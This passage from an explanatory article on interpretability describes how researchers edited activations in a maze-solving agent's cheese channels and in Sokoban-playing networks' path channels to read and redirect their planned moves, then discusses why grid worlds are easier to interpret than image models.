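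A stricter version of this test gave weaker results. It averaged the change in the probabilities of all moves over every open square:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the cheese channels carried only the cheese's location, the figure of 0.88% should be close to zero, so they probably carry something else too. The figure is an average and may understate the channels' role, because it includes many squares in corridors where there is little to decide.

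Next, the researchers tried to redirect the network by manually setting one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. In many mazes, the network then went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The layer's 16×16 grid covers a maze of up to 25×25 squares, so an edit targets a small region rather than an exact square.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest route. If a route has four moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is the fourth root of their product, or 0.78. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

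These scores don't measure how often the agent reaches a square. A network that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would follow a 20-move route without a mistake about once in 6,000 attempts. That figure doesn't measure the agent's success rate either, because the real average covers both squares that are easy to reach and squares that are hard to reach, and the network can also reach a square after a wrong turn.

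The edits worked best for squares near the route from the start, at the bottom left, to the top right corner, and the score fell with distance from that route. But the unedited network was also less likely to go to squares farther from it, and edits to seven of the channels raised the score at every distance. When the researchers copied values from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent often went to the top right instead.

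The network sometimes ignores real cheese too, so we would expect some of these failures even if the edit worked like real cheese. A simple statistical model using three distances between the cheese, the fork and the top right-hand corner correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The fairest comparison is therefore with real cheese on the target square. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

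Mini and colleagues also recorded the whole layer in a maze with and without cheese and subtracted the difference from the network's activations. This often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The difference from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its place in the first, as the position hypothesis predicts. Adding the difference did not make the network seek the cheese more, so a channel's effect can level off.

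A channel can also mark something's presence with strongly negative values instead of high ones. In *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up with several targets, such values marked the regions of interest and moved towards zero as the agent collected the objects.

### Planned moves on a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in the following studies have three convolutional layers, each with a memory: it receives its own previous output along with new input. The network runs all three layers three times before every move. Each layer has one position for every square of the grid.

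Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the network's plans in its position vectors. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, with "never" as a possible answer to both. A probe that read only the 32 channels at a square did almost as well as one that read the surrounding 3×3 squares, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

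A probe could pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. Each answer k has its own direction w_k, a list of 32 weights, which they added to the position vector g at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could take either a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either. Normally the network chooses the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

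| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The real directions did much better than random directions of about the same length, especially in the third layer. This is strong evidence that the network acts on the plan stored at those squares. The random directions varied widely in their success, and some probably worked by disrupting the short route.

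### One channel for each direction

Bush and colleagues edited directions that combined all 32 channels. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that single channels were enough in another network of the same design. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers. Twenty stand for future pushes of a box up, down, left or right, and ten for future moves of the agent. Another 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

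Some squares need more than one entry, since one box may cross a square moving right and another may later cross it moving down. The network has separate channels for moves within about ten steps and for later ones. Once the first box has passed, the entry for the second box's move shifts from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

To test whether these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory before each move but let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 random path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

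They then edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box and agent channels together worked in 88.1% of cases, editing only the box channels in 86.3%, and editing only the agent channels in 53.2%. The last figure is lower partly because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing with probes, as in the earlier study *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), worked in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Probes can give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, which may explain why editing the right channels directly worked better.

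Two details don't fit the usual reading of positions. Four of the channels, one for each direction, encode the agent's next move on every square at once. Editing these channels worked 99.7% of the time, but their maps don't show where the agent is. Many other maps are displaced by a square or two. For example, one channel for the agent's upward moves marks them two squares up and one to the left of where they will happen.

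The imaginary 21-pixel kernel also produced a fixed displacement, which weight sharing does not prevent. In this network, the displacement may come from the first two layers, whose 4×4 kernels have no central square. Later layers can correct for it because it is the same everywhere on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the displacement for each channel and shifted the maps back before interpreting them. Without this correction, someone who edited the square under the bright spot would have changed the plan for a neighbouring square.

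### How the plan spreads from square to square

The kernels between path channels show how the network builds its plans. A box or a target first activates the squares beside it, and the kernels then extend the path by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Here is a simplified version for one row, with a box on square 0 and a target on square 6. A 1 means "push the box right from here":

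```
square            0 1 2 3 4 5 6
start             1 0 0 0 0 1 0
after one step    1 1 0 0 1 1 0
after two steps   1 1 1 1 1 1 0
```

At every step, a square becomes 1 if either neighbour is already 1. The target contributes a large negative value that keeps its own square at 0, so the last 1 doesn't spread onto it. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue in a straight line.

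Negative values also let the network abandon a dead end. When a path runs into a wall, the wall square gets a negative value, and the same kernels carry it back along the path. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making such negative values positive where the plan on a neighbouring square was about to collapse. This prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall.

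If two routes remain, channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. In another test, they wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. It normally finds short routes because they connect first, so giving a long route a head start can make the network choose it.

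This account of the kernels also led to an improvement on larger boards. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, and on larger ones its plans faded before reaching the target. It could solve a certain zigzag puzzle only up to 15×15. Multiplying the relevant kernels by 1.2 raised that limit to 25×25, but larger factors could make the activations chaotic.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different starting weights. But they could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they could not explain when the network switches from one box to another or why a small change to an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the network's plan.

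### Why grid worlds suit the reading better

The edits were more predictable on the Sokoban board than in photographs or generated pictures. One reason is that its positions line up with meaningful units:

| | Scene classifier | Church generator | Maze network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in the edited layer | 14×14 | 8×8 | 16×16 | 10×10 |
| Distance between positions | 16 pixels | 32 pixels | about 1.6 squares | 1 square |
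| Channels in the layer | 512 | 512 | 128 | 32 |

A Sokoban square either holds a box or doesn't, but a 32-pixel cell in a picture of a church may contain half a door, some wall and a branch, and the cell's edges have no significance in the scene.

The game's rules are also local. As Bush and colleagues point out, what happens on a square depends on the squares next to it, which a 3×3 kernel covers. By contrast, whether a photograph shows a ski resort may depend on snow in one corner and a lift in another. A door depends on the building around it, so the same edit has different effects in different places.

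Sokoban also has far fewer patterns to represent than photographs do. Four directions, a few kinds of object and two time ranges account for most of the Sokoban channels, and a researcher can check each label against what the agent does next. A photograph contains thousands of patterns that blend into one another, and people can disagree about whether a channel detects cats, cars or V shapes. The Sokoban network also reuses its channels every time it runs, so a "box right" channel must keep roughly the same meaning from one step to the next. A classifier doesn't need this consistency because it runs each layer only once.

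Finally, the Sokoban network must preserve information about position through to its last step, which uses each position separately, because the correct move depends on which square the box is on. Many classifiers average over positions, and those that don't still produce only one set of scores for the whole photograph. A network that labels every pixel of a street scene would be a fairer test of this interpretation on photographs. A researcher could switch on a car channel at a position on the road, then at one in the sky, and see whether the network labels a car at each.
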